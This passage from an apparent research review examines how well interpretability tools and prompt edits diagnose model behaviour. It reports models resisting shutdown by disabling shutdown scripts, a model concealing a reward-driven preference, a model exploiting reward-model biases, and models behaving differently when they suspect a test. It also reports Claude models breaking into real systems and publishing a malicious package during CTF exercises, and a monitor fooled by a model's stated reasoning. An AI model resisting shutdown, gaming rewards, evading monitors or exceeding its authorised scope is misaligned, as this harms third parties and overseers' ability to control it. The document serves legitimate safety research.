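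Adding a direction made from the word "mouse" might also just make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, included a formula that rewarded even numbers. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one token in the formula and added the resulting direction at that token. Odd answers became much more common, and a random direction had less effect. The model's preference for even numbers depended on the size of the promised reward and did not seem to appear when the researchers used the model through Anthropic's public interface.

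The team also tested NLAs on a model whose problem they already knew, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew about these biases and was exploiting them. Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded without seeing any of the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. Success depended on the layer the NLA was trained on, and NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never connected them with reward models. An NLA's failure to mention an idea is therefore weak evidence that the idea is absent, which also weakens the argument that the model that wrote 491 had no intention to deceive beforehand.

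### Prompt edits that leave the mechanism open

An input edit can clearly affect misbehaviour without revealing why. For example, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky AI behaviour, tested shutdown resistance by warning models mid-task that their machine would shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) attributes shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro to a misguided attempt to finish what the model interpreted as its main goal. The researchers based this diagnosis on the model's written reasoning. They then stated in the prompt that complying with a shutdown took priority over the task, and the resistance disappeared.

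The edit shows that Gemini's resistance depended on the instructions, but several mechanisms could explain this. Gemini may have resisted because it was unclear which instruction took priority. It may instead have resisted because a shutdown would prevent it from finishing, until an explicit instruction outweighed that consideration. It may also have a general tendency to keep itself running that clear instructions can override. To separate these explanations, researchers could announce the shutdown after the model has finished its last task. A model that resists only to complete its work would then have no reason to interfere.

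Palisade Research tested other models with increasingly firm instructions, the last of which said that allowing the shutdown should take priority over any other instruction. Clearer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the shutdown script. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, reports that the models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Uncertainty about priority doesn't easily explain this result, because developers usually train models to give the system prompt more authority, so placing the instruction there should have made its priority clearer.

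### Unspoken suspicion of a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so good results are hard to interpret. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned this suspicion in its reasoning much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this limited the value of its own tests. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

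In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test, but the NLA output described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The diagnosis would be that signs of artificiality (X) made the model suspicious (Z), and that this suspicion caused the good behaviour (Y).

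Researchers cannot test this diagnosis with a small edit to the input. The suspicion may come from the whole scenario rather than from one word, so removing its cause means rewriting much of the prompt. Researchers also cannot confirm that the rewrite removed the suspicion, because they cannot directly observe the model's beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether signs of suspicion in the NLA's descriptions rose and fell when they should. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as suspicious if the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test.

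The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing tests. By comparison, it flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion.

They then made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic. For example, they turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory and wanted to identify it. Signs of suspicion fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be noise. The edit also removes the exam format, and an NLA may describe a prompt as an exam question even if the model has not concluded that it is being tested. The researchers had trouble writing grading instructions that distinguished such descriptions from signs of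 suspicion, though their final grader agreed with human judgements on 97 percent of 186 descriptions.

As a third check, the researchers steered the model. They subtracted its activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt stating that it was being tested, then added or subtracted the resulting direction while it worked. Adding the direction increased signs of suspicion in the NLA's output on six evaluations, and subtracting it reduced them. This confirms that the NLA can detect such a direction when researchers change it, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model was suspicious before the edit.

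The method can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, the model openly expressed suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA detected it in. The descriptions did not mention a test even at tokens right next to the model's statement that it suspected one. An earlier version of the measurement in the Anthropic system card found very high rates of unspoken suspicion on the same test. The difference presumably comes from the describing tool or the grader, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often the model suspected a test.

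To test whether Opus 4.6's suspicion of being tested changes its behaviour, Anthropic subtracted four directions connected with testing or fiction from the model's activations and reran its safety tests. As a control, it used directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing or fiction, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Subtracting the direction that separated "testing" from "conversation" moderately increased misbehaviour in automated audits, especially cooperation with harmful requests. Subtracting the other three directions or the controls had much smaller effects.

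Opus 4.6 may have behaved better because it suspected a test. Anthropic also considered that noticing suspicious prompts may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would show the same caution in real use. If the other three directions represent similar ideas, it is unclear why they had so little effect.

Blackmail and two other serious forms of misbehaviour remained near zero under all the edits. On the blackmail test, subtracting the "testing" direction nearly eliminated the model's open statements of suspicion that it was being tested, but unspoken signs of suspicion remained fairly common. The low rates therefore don't show how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real.

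### Break-ins by models told they were in a simulation

The opposite problem arose when Claude models treated real systems as part of an exercise. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes three break-ins during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a secret. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's first diagnosis was that they attacked real companies because they believed the targets were simulated.

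In September, Anthropic revised this diagnosis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. The investigators had since edited the transcripts at important points, restarted the models from there, and counted how often they continued the attack. The results differed between models.

Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The investigators added either more evidence that the company was real or a notice that access was not permitted.

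| Edit to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, bypass a login or scan the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration record of an established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Banner on the website forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record serves as a control edit because it adds evidence that the situation is real without mentioning permission. The percentages are consistent with 48 runs per condition. If that count is right, the record reduced attacks by 2 ± 19 percentage points and the banner reduced them by 46 ± 18, so the banner clearly had an effect, but the record could still have had a moderate one.

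Anthropic concluded that the attack seemed to depend on the model's belief that it was authorised. But a notice forbidding access could also stop a model that had never considered whether it had permission. When the investigators replayed important moments, the model's reasoning raised ownership or permission in only 1.5 percent of runs. When they asked directly, the model said it was authorised in 75 percent of its answers, but it conceded every time that it was not when they asked who had given permission. The attack may therefore have depended less on a belief about permission than on the lack of a reminder that permission was necessary.

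In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Its reasoning described the internet as a simulation throughout. When the investigators added evidence that the internet was real, at the point just before the model committed to this plan, the model acknowledged that it might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45 percent of runs, roughly the same as before.

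If the stated belief had caused the attack, changing the belief this much should have made the attack less frequent. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. In 22 percent of the runs with that statement, the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. Weak doubts may not have been enough to deter the model, or it may have treated the explicit statement as a warning to stop.

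The investigators also suspected that the model continued partly because it had already started. They inserted a reminder that the exercise covered only named systems. The model stopped in 90 percent of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when the model took three turns in between.

An internal research model appeared more cautious because, in one run, it recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. When investigators replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs, so the single run was misleading. It never stopped when they replaced the name with a fictitious one. They also inserted sentences into the model's reasoning and let it continue. It always stopped after a statement that the situation was real and never after a statement that it was simulated. A neutral sentence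 raised the rate to 14 percent, so inserting text may have had a small effect of its own.

The investigators used NLAs to look for doubts that Mythos 5 did not express. In 44 of the 234 actions (19 percent) where the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic considered this weak evidence. Because NLAs sometimes produce false descriptions, the result would be more informative if compared with the rate for similar actions in a real simulation. For some of the model's answers to follow-up questions, the descriptions also mentioned building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the NLA may have been describing only the text.

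One of the clearest results concerns an AI model that monitored transcripts for dangerous behaviour, rather than the models that carried out the attacks. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. Anthropic suspected that it had accepted Mythos 5's repeated claims about a simulation. When the investigators removed the written reasoning but kept the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

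Anthropic then tried to reproduce the behaviour in simulated exercises. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. That was correct in a simulation, so these exercises can't show whether the newer models would mistake a real situation on the internet for a fake one.

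The investigators had less success finding a cause in training than they had with the Russian replies. They found milder examples of biased reasoning in the training records, but these did not become more common as training went on, and they identified no single cause. They did find that more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits helped. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained from the same halfway point with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8.

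## Controlled tests of named features: how many hold up

Audits and incident investigations yield a few diagnoses of behaviour that someone has already noticed, so they can't show how often diagnoses hold up. Several other studies apply one test to dozens or hundreds of features, but they usually test only one link of a diagnosis. Some test the link from X to Z by checking whether a feature responds to what its label describes. Others test the link from Z to Y by checking whether changing the feature changes the output.

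### Explanations of single neurons

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activity on sample texts, and the explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8.

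They treated each explanation as a claim that its neuron is active on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else. The neuron explained as "days of the week", for example, was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". On average, 64 percent of the words and phrases that an explanation covered activated its neuron, and the explanation covered 50 percent of those that activated it. As a control, they paired explanations with random neurons, and these explanations did not predict when the neurons were active.

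The original scores were misleading because they were based on only ten text samples per neuron, five of which contained its strongest activations. For example, if a neuron responds only to "2000", the explanation "2000 and 2001" would usually get a perfect score, because "2001" would rarely appear in the other five samples.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the output in the way their explanations suggest. If a neuron represents years, replacing its value on "The year after 2023 is" with its value on the same prompt with another year should change the answer to match. They found no evidence that the neurons affected the output this way. Single neurons often respond to several concepts, so we can't use this result to predict how SAE features will perform.

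### "Reasoning" features and inserted words

Researchers have looked for features that represent reasoning by comparing a model's activations on step-by-step solutions with those on other text. These solutions also contain many words like "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that responds only to such words would pass the comparison. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how many of the features found this way depend on these words.

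They used 22 configurations, each combining a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning texts. In each one, they selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between the reasoning texts and ordinary web text. They then identified the words on which each feature was most active and inserted a few of them into the web text, a method called token injection. They usually inserted three words, but also tried short phrases and words with their usual context. They measured the effect as

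d = (mean activity with the words − mean activity without them) / standard deviation

Inserting three words into a web page doesn't make it an argument, so a feature for reasoning should remain inactive. Yet 45 to 90 percent of the candidate features in each configuration became significantly more active, with an effect size d of at least 0.2.

That threshold is low. In the 14 configurations on the three main models, 1,036 of 1,400 candidates (74 percent) reached it, but only 614 (44 percent) reached 0.8, the conventional standard for a large effect. Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting the words, kept the largest effect, and compared it with unaltered text rather than with text containing other inserted words. Some of the small effects may therefore come from chance or from the disruption of inserting any words, though these are less likely to explain the large effects.

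They then used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples to the features that had passed. The model proposed a pattern that might activate each feature, based on the texts where the feature was most active. It wrote new text with the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning texts to remove the pattern but keep the reasoning. New text counted as a counterexample if the feature's activity exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if the activity stayed below 5 percent of that maximum.

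Ma and colleagues ran the search on 248 features, at most 20 per configuration, with up to ten rounds for Gemini on each feature. They judged that none represented reasoning. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

None of these features reliably detects reasoning, but they could still be related to it. A feature could track reasoning on most texts and still fail the test because a capable model wrote a few texts designed to defeat it. Running the same search on features whose meaning is clear would show whether any feature can pass.

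Ma and colleagues suggest that SAEs favour recurring words because their training penalises feature activity. Suppose reasoning text adds 1 unit along the direction for a common word, plus a varied component of the same overall size spread over 100 other directions, typically about 0.1 in each. If the penalty reduces every value by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero, the SAE keeps 0.8 units along the common word's direction but only about 1 percent of the varied component's squared size, because few of that component's values exceed 0.2. If this explanation is right, reasoning may be present in the activations even if no single feature represents it.

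They also amplified three of the features in one model while it answered exam questions. They call the changes minimal, but accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent. They did not test a random direction of the same size for comparison, so these drops could reflect general damage to the model.

### Features that predict wrong answers

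A feature that is active when a model makes mistakes may help cause them, or it may just be active on hard questions. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these possibilities apart in two small Gemma 3 models on eight multiple-choice datasets.

They started with 81,304 candidates and screened out features that strongly depended on the letter of the correct answer, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options or the topic. After further filtering, they kept 55. They set each feature to zero, set it to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations, on up to ten prompts where it was most active. For comparison, they made the same edits to randomly chosen active features. They measured the margin between the correct answer and its strongest competitor:

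m = (score of the correct letter) − (score of the highest-scoring wrong letter)

Edits to the question or the answer options changed the margin by 0.187 on average when they used the selected features, compared with 0.146 when they used random features. The selected features corrected 0.189 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 0.058 percent for random features. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but both effects are tiny. In 41,280 edits, the selected features corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 right answers wrong.

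The selected features therefore have slightly more influence than random ones, but editing them is not a way to correct errors. The direction of their effects also varied when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options. The researchers edited one feature at a time, so they could have missed errors that depend on several features together.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for finding features that predict errors. Of the 711 features it used, 679 (95.5 percent) failed their screen for dependence on format and topic. This figure overstates the problem because the screen ranks features against one another and rejects any in the top fifth on at least one of four measures. If the four rankings were unrelated, about 59 percent of features would fail in any one setting (1 − 0.8⁴). Edits to HalluSAE's features at the last token of the prompt changed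 the margin by 1.76 on average, about ten times as much as edits to the selected features did there, but they corrected only five answers and made nine correct answers wrong.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why good predictors can have so little effect. In its simplest example, a network holds two numbers that are always equal and outputs the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it doesn't affect the output. Observing the network in normal use can't reveal this, because the two numbers never differ.

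The network's gradient can reveal it. The gradient ∇F measures how fast the output F changes as each number in the activation changes, so for a small edit Δ

change in output ≈ Δ · ∇F

In the example, the gradient for the first number is zero. Guo and colleagues compared gradient-based and probe-based estimates on four model-SAE pairs. When removing a feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 percent of cases, and the probe in 17 to 35 percent. The probe did worse than guessing partly because it often predicted zero, which they counted as wrong. It did so because it read only the last token, and many features were active only on earlier ones.

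In one case, a model completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a standard method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 34.9 to 40.3 percent, with an edit only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration. The gradient is also only a local estimate, and it became inaccurate for most features when they steered at five times the feature's highest natural activity.

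### Labels and the effects of steering

Researchers usually check an SAE feature's label by steering with the feature at one strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) tested several strengths and found effects that the labels do not predict.

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts". The model included a disclaimer in 88 percent of its answers to questions about itself. Strongly suppressing the feature reduced this to 3 percent, as expected from the label. But amplifying it also reduced disclaimers, to 34 percent, and the model described itself as deep in contemplation. Most of these answers were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 were intact, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The contemplative voice could therefore be mostly a result of the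 model's output breaking down.

A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gives better evidence. Moderately suppressing it reduced disclaimers from 97 to 61 percent and raised the share of answers written as "we" from 6 to 100 percent. Nearly nine in ten answers remained intact. The feature's label was right about the disclaimers but didn't indicate the larger shift to "we".

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened 50 features in Qwen for similar changes of voice. Their rule flagged one, which they rejected on inspection, and missed the disclaimer feature that had prompted the search. They declined to estimate how common such changes are, because Qwen's text usually broke down at the strengths needed to produce them.

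Testing features one at a time can miss the effect of suppressing them together. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features left answers to unrelated requests, such as a request for a tomato soup recipe, intact, but suppressing all three produced meaningless placeholder codes in 7 of 72 answers. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount produced such codes in 6 of 2,400 answers, and suppressing five other sets of three features produced none in 360.

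Features with similar labels can also have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active on the word "green" when a model was asked the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other left it unchanged. The second feature also represents green, but it had strong connections to later features for hexadecimal colour codes, such as 00FF00 for green. When the researchers asked for the code instead, inhibiting this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

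The team assembled ten groups of three to five lookalike features, with exactly one feature in each group that changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking would average 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts on which each feature was most active. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.355. Anthropic presents this as preliminary work. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, and because every group was built to include one effective feature, the test can't be used to estimate how many features have no effect.

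Narrower labels do much better. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used a model's weights to find features that should promote a group of related words, such as "freezer" and "cold". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models qualified. In each of 16 tests on different layers of two models, they removed 100 such features and compared each one's effect on its predicted word with that of a similar-sized feature active at the same position. The labelled feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs.

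This test is easy to pass. Liu and Deng selected features whose directions align with the weights that produce the predicted words, so removing the features should affect those words. They also tested each feature on the prompt where it was most active. The result shows that a feature can have the direct effect its weights suggest, but diagnosing a failure also requires showing that the effect is large enough to cause it on an ordinary prompt.

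### Failed repairs and refuted diagnoses

A test refutes a diagnosis if it shows that either link in the diagnosis is false. A repair can fail, meaning the edit doesn't produce the right answer, even when both links are true.

In the invented Python example, the assistant might still refuse after researchers turned down the "violence" feature, because of self-repair. Or it might stop refusing but give garbled instructions. Either way, the fix would have failed even though the feature had caused the refusals.

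In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which described hazards such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 of the hazards and missed 79. A probe on its activations did far better, ranking the hazardous case above the harmless one in 98.2 percent of pairs.

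The researchers trained an SAE and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They set the 20 most strongly associated features to their average activation on the hazards Qwen had recognised. This corrected none of the 79 misses and reversed none of the 65 correct detections. Doubling the activation also changed nothing, nor did editing random features.

Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But when random edits also have no effect, the edit may have been too weak. The researchers chose features that distinguish hazardous cases from harmless ones, but a repair needs features that distinguish recognised hazards from missed ones. The probe's success suggests that Qwen already represented most of the missed hazards as hazards, so raising the chosen features to their level in recognised cases may have changed little.

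The SAE may also have been poor. It had 16,384 features but was trained on only 62,662 activations, fewer than four per feature. About 1,455 features were active on a typical token, which is a lot for a tool meant to break an activation into a few parts.

They tried three other methods. One used Steerling-8B, a model built to reason through named medical concepts. The other two calculated a direction from the difference between Qwen's average activations on recognised and missed hazards, then added it to Qwen's activations. The table gives the strongest result for each of these last two methods and the main result for the others.

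| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85 corrected, 29 of 47 lost |
| Set SAE features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79 corrected, 0 of 65 lost |
| Add a direction at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None |
| Add a direction at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | None at this strength |

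The concept edits did no better than random ones. The directions helped only at high strengths. At the lowest strength with full results, they corrected about as many cases as they spoiled. A random direction at half the strength shown for layer 23 corrected three cases and spoiled nine, so the gain at layer 23 probably depends on the direction.

The count of 79 misses is doubtful. The study used keywords to decide whether Qwen had recognised a hazard, and these did not match phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better set of keywords raised the share of hazards counted as recognised from 45 to 73 percent, or from 65 to about 105 cases, so roughly 40 of the 79 misses may not have been errors. The study is good evidence that these methods did not reliably correct Qwen's errors, but it did not test a specific explanation of why Qwen missed a hazard.

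### When the tool is at fault

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that an edit can fail because researchers chose the wrong features from an otherwise usable SAE. In the middle layers of the models studied, a few very large values dominate the activations, so one direction accounts for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance. An SAE can rebuild this direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run tends to find a different combination.

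The features in such a combination partly cancel one another, so removing one damages the model's output and makes that feature look important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in a second SAE trained on the same data, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

The usual measure of an SAE's quality, the share of variance explained, does not reveal the problem. If one direction accounts for 99.9 percent of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it perfectly, missing a third of the remaining variance lowers this share by only 0.03 percentage points. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the variance overall but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

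Delisle and Tan tested the consequences on a grammar task. They chose five of the 50 top-ranked features and copied their values from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse. The edit succeeded if the model switched between "is" and "are" after this copy but not after a copy from a sentence where only another noun had changed. With the usual ranking, the success rate was zero in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. When the ranking excluded features aligned with the dominant direction, the rate rose to 9.0, 31.9 and 4.2 percent, with the same models, SAEs and task.

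In Gemma 2 2B, where the dominant direction is weaker, the success rate was 64 to 65 percent with either ranking, so the zeros alone don't rule out a role for SAE features in this grammar task.

This fault probably doesn't explain the failure to correct missed hazards. Basu and colleagues edited the same layer of nearly the same Qwen model, but they used an older type of SAE. When Delisle and Tan tested that type, its top-ranked features recurred in 97 percent of comparisons.

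Simpler faults can also produce a null result. In a small test model described in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), the right feature was known, but the software steered it in the wrong direction. This pushed the output into a range that the model cuts off at zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. In a preliminary check in *Many Are My Names* (2026), removing a single feature rarely changed behaviour already known to depend on it. According to the paper, other features may carry the same signal, so its tests steer in both directions instead.

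### The rates side by side

The table leaves out the grammar experiment and the attempts to correct missed hazards because their failures do not show whether a feature's label or suspected role was wrong.

| Study | Claim tested | Edit | Control | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | An explanation describes what activates a neuron | New sentences | Random pairings of neurons and explanations | 300 high-scoring explanations | 64% of covered phrases activated the neuron; explanations covered 50% of those that did |
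| Ma and colleagues, token injection | A feature responds to reasoning rather than to a few words | Insert words into web text | Unaltered text | 100 features in each of 22 configurations | 10–55% passed |
| Ma and colleagues, counterexamples | A feature responds to reasoning in any wording | New texts and paraphrases | No feature of known meaning | 248 features that had passed token injection | 0 passed |
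| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Features that predict errors can correct them | Change one feature | Random active features | Edits to the question or options where the answer was wrong | 0.189% corrected, against 0.058% |
| Guo and colleagues | A probe predicts the direction of an edit's effect | Remove one feature | Prediction from the gradient | Removals that had an effect | 17–35% correct, against 91–97% |
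| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen | A label predicts the effects of steering | Steer at several strengths | Random directions | 50 features in one model | No rate |
| Anthropic | Strongly activating texts reveal which lookalike affects the answer | Inhibit one feature | Random ranking | 10 groups of 3–5 features | Average rank 0.457, against 0.5 |
| Liu and Deng | A feature affects the word that its weights predict | Remove one feature | Similar-sized feature at the same position | 100 features in each of 16 tests | 88–100% had the larger effect |

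These figures can't be averaged into an overall rate at which features hold up. Some count features and others count edits, so in a pooled total the tens of thousands of edits to multiple-choice answers would far outweigh the 248 features in the counterexample search. The researchers also chose their features in very different ways, from taking those with the highest-scoring explanations to building groups in which exactly one member would work. They also applied different standards, so a feature could pass Liu and Deng's test by promoting the word "therefore" and fail Ma and colleagues' test for the same reason. A developer can't use any of these percentages as the probability that a new diagnosis is correct.

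## Thousands of prompt-edit experiments on everyday behaviour

The controlled studies mostly tested features inside a model, whereas CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) changes only the prompt. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduced it as a way for AI agents to find and explain unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In the chain X → Z → Y, its experiments show whether changing X changes Y, but they do not measure Z. The researchers treat an explanation as a claim about behaviour rather than internal computation, so CHIVE's figures are not survival rates for diagnoses. They do indicate how reliable prompt edits are, and they can be used to test whether reading a model's activations helps predict an edit's effect.

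### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

CHIVE first samples 30 responses from the model under study for each prompt. The main runs used 4,714 prompts, mostly real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

Claude Opus 4.6 then screens the responses and rates how unexpected they are from 1 to 5. If the rating is at least 3 and the behaviour occurs in at least 30 percent of the responses, Opus defines the behaviour with a yes/no question that a reader can answer from a single response. The question stays fixed for the rest of the investigation, because an investigator that could redefine the behaviour after seeing the results could make almost any edit look successful.

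In the third step, an Opus agent investigates by running about 10 to 15 experiments. For each one, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answers the frozen question for every response, which gives the behaviour rate. Finally, Opus verifies the explanation by scoring how well the experiments support it. CHIVE keeps explanations that average at least 8 out of 10 over five scores. Since Opus both writes and verifies the explanations, it may miss its own mistakes. An investigation costs about $2.

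The researchers expect many of the explanations to be incomplete or partly wrong, so they base their evaluation on the individual experiments. From each investigation, they take up to four experiments and turn each into a claim that a particular edit changes the behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out experiments in between. The gap helps because the 95 percent margin of error for a difference between two sets of 30 responses can reach 25 points.

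### A function that Gemma misread

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script's function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds the result down and adds min. With max = 10 and min = 2, the rounded number is from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma said it returned a number from 2 to 9, as if max were the upper limit.

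Gemma made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else in the script, the count fell to 1 of 30, a difference of 83 ± 14 percentage points. The table gives approximate error rates for this and other edits.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
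| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Rename the parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename only max, as "a" | 17% |
| Rename them "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Rename only min, as "offset" | 7% |
| Rename them "a" and "b" | 3% |

Removing the rest of the script had little effect on the error. Names that suggest limits, such as "upper" and "lower", preserved much of the error, while changing either of the original names removed most of it. These results strongly support the explanation that the names caused Gemma's error.

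The investigator's report is less convincing when it lists as refuted the idea that Gemma was avoiding pointing out a bug, since asking for bugs cut the error rate by 44 points. The evaluation would leave this claim out, because the change is too small to count the claim as true and too large to count it as false. The example shows why the researchers were right not to treat the written explanations as ground truth.

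The experiments also don't identify the internal mechanism. The parameter names might activate a feature for numerical ranges that outweighs the arithmetic. Or Gemma might treat the function as a common JavaScript one that has the same parameter names but multiplies by the difference between max and min. Renaming the parameters could reduce the error in either case.

### Edits that change too much or do not reproduce

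The Gemma run produced 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims. The researchers then applied three filters.

| Stage | Claims left |
|---|---|
| All claims | 4,433 |
| The explanation is concrete, and true and false claims are balanced | 1,637 |
| The result reproduces | 1,433 |
| The edit changes only one thing | 1,294 |

The first filter removes vague explanations, such as the claim that some combination of story elements makes the model choose a certain name for a character. At this stage the researchers also selected equal numbers of true and false claims, so the final split of 682 true and 612 false doesn't show how often the investigator's hypotheses were right.

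The second filter checks whether an edit's result depends on its exact wording. The researchers describe each edit by its purpose, such as changing an athlete to a musician, and another agent writes its own version and runs it on the model. For Gemma, 204 of 1,637 claims (12 percent) failed this check. The third filter removes confounded edits, which change several things at once. A judge that doesn't know the outcome compares the original and edited prompts and flags any additional changes. This removed another 139 claims (10 percent of those remaining). In the other runs, each of these two checks also kept about 90 percent of claims.

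These are useful estimates of how often prompt edits go wrong, even when a capable agent designs them. They are probably too low for prompt edits in general, because the first filter removed the vaguest cases. In the invented Python example, the result of replacing "kill" with "stop" would fail to reproduce if the model still refused after "kill" was replaced with "end". A researcher who tries only one rewording could easily miss this.

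### Judging explanations by the predictions they allow

Researchers can use the claims to grade explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this standard to language models' free-text explanations. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, its explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

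They used two measures, both calculated over the related questions for which the explanation implies an answer:

precision = share of these questions on which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between these questions

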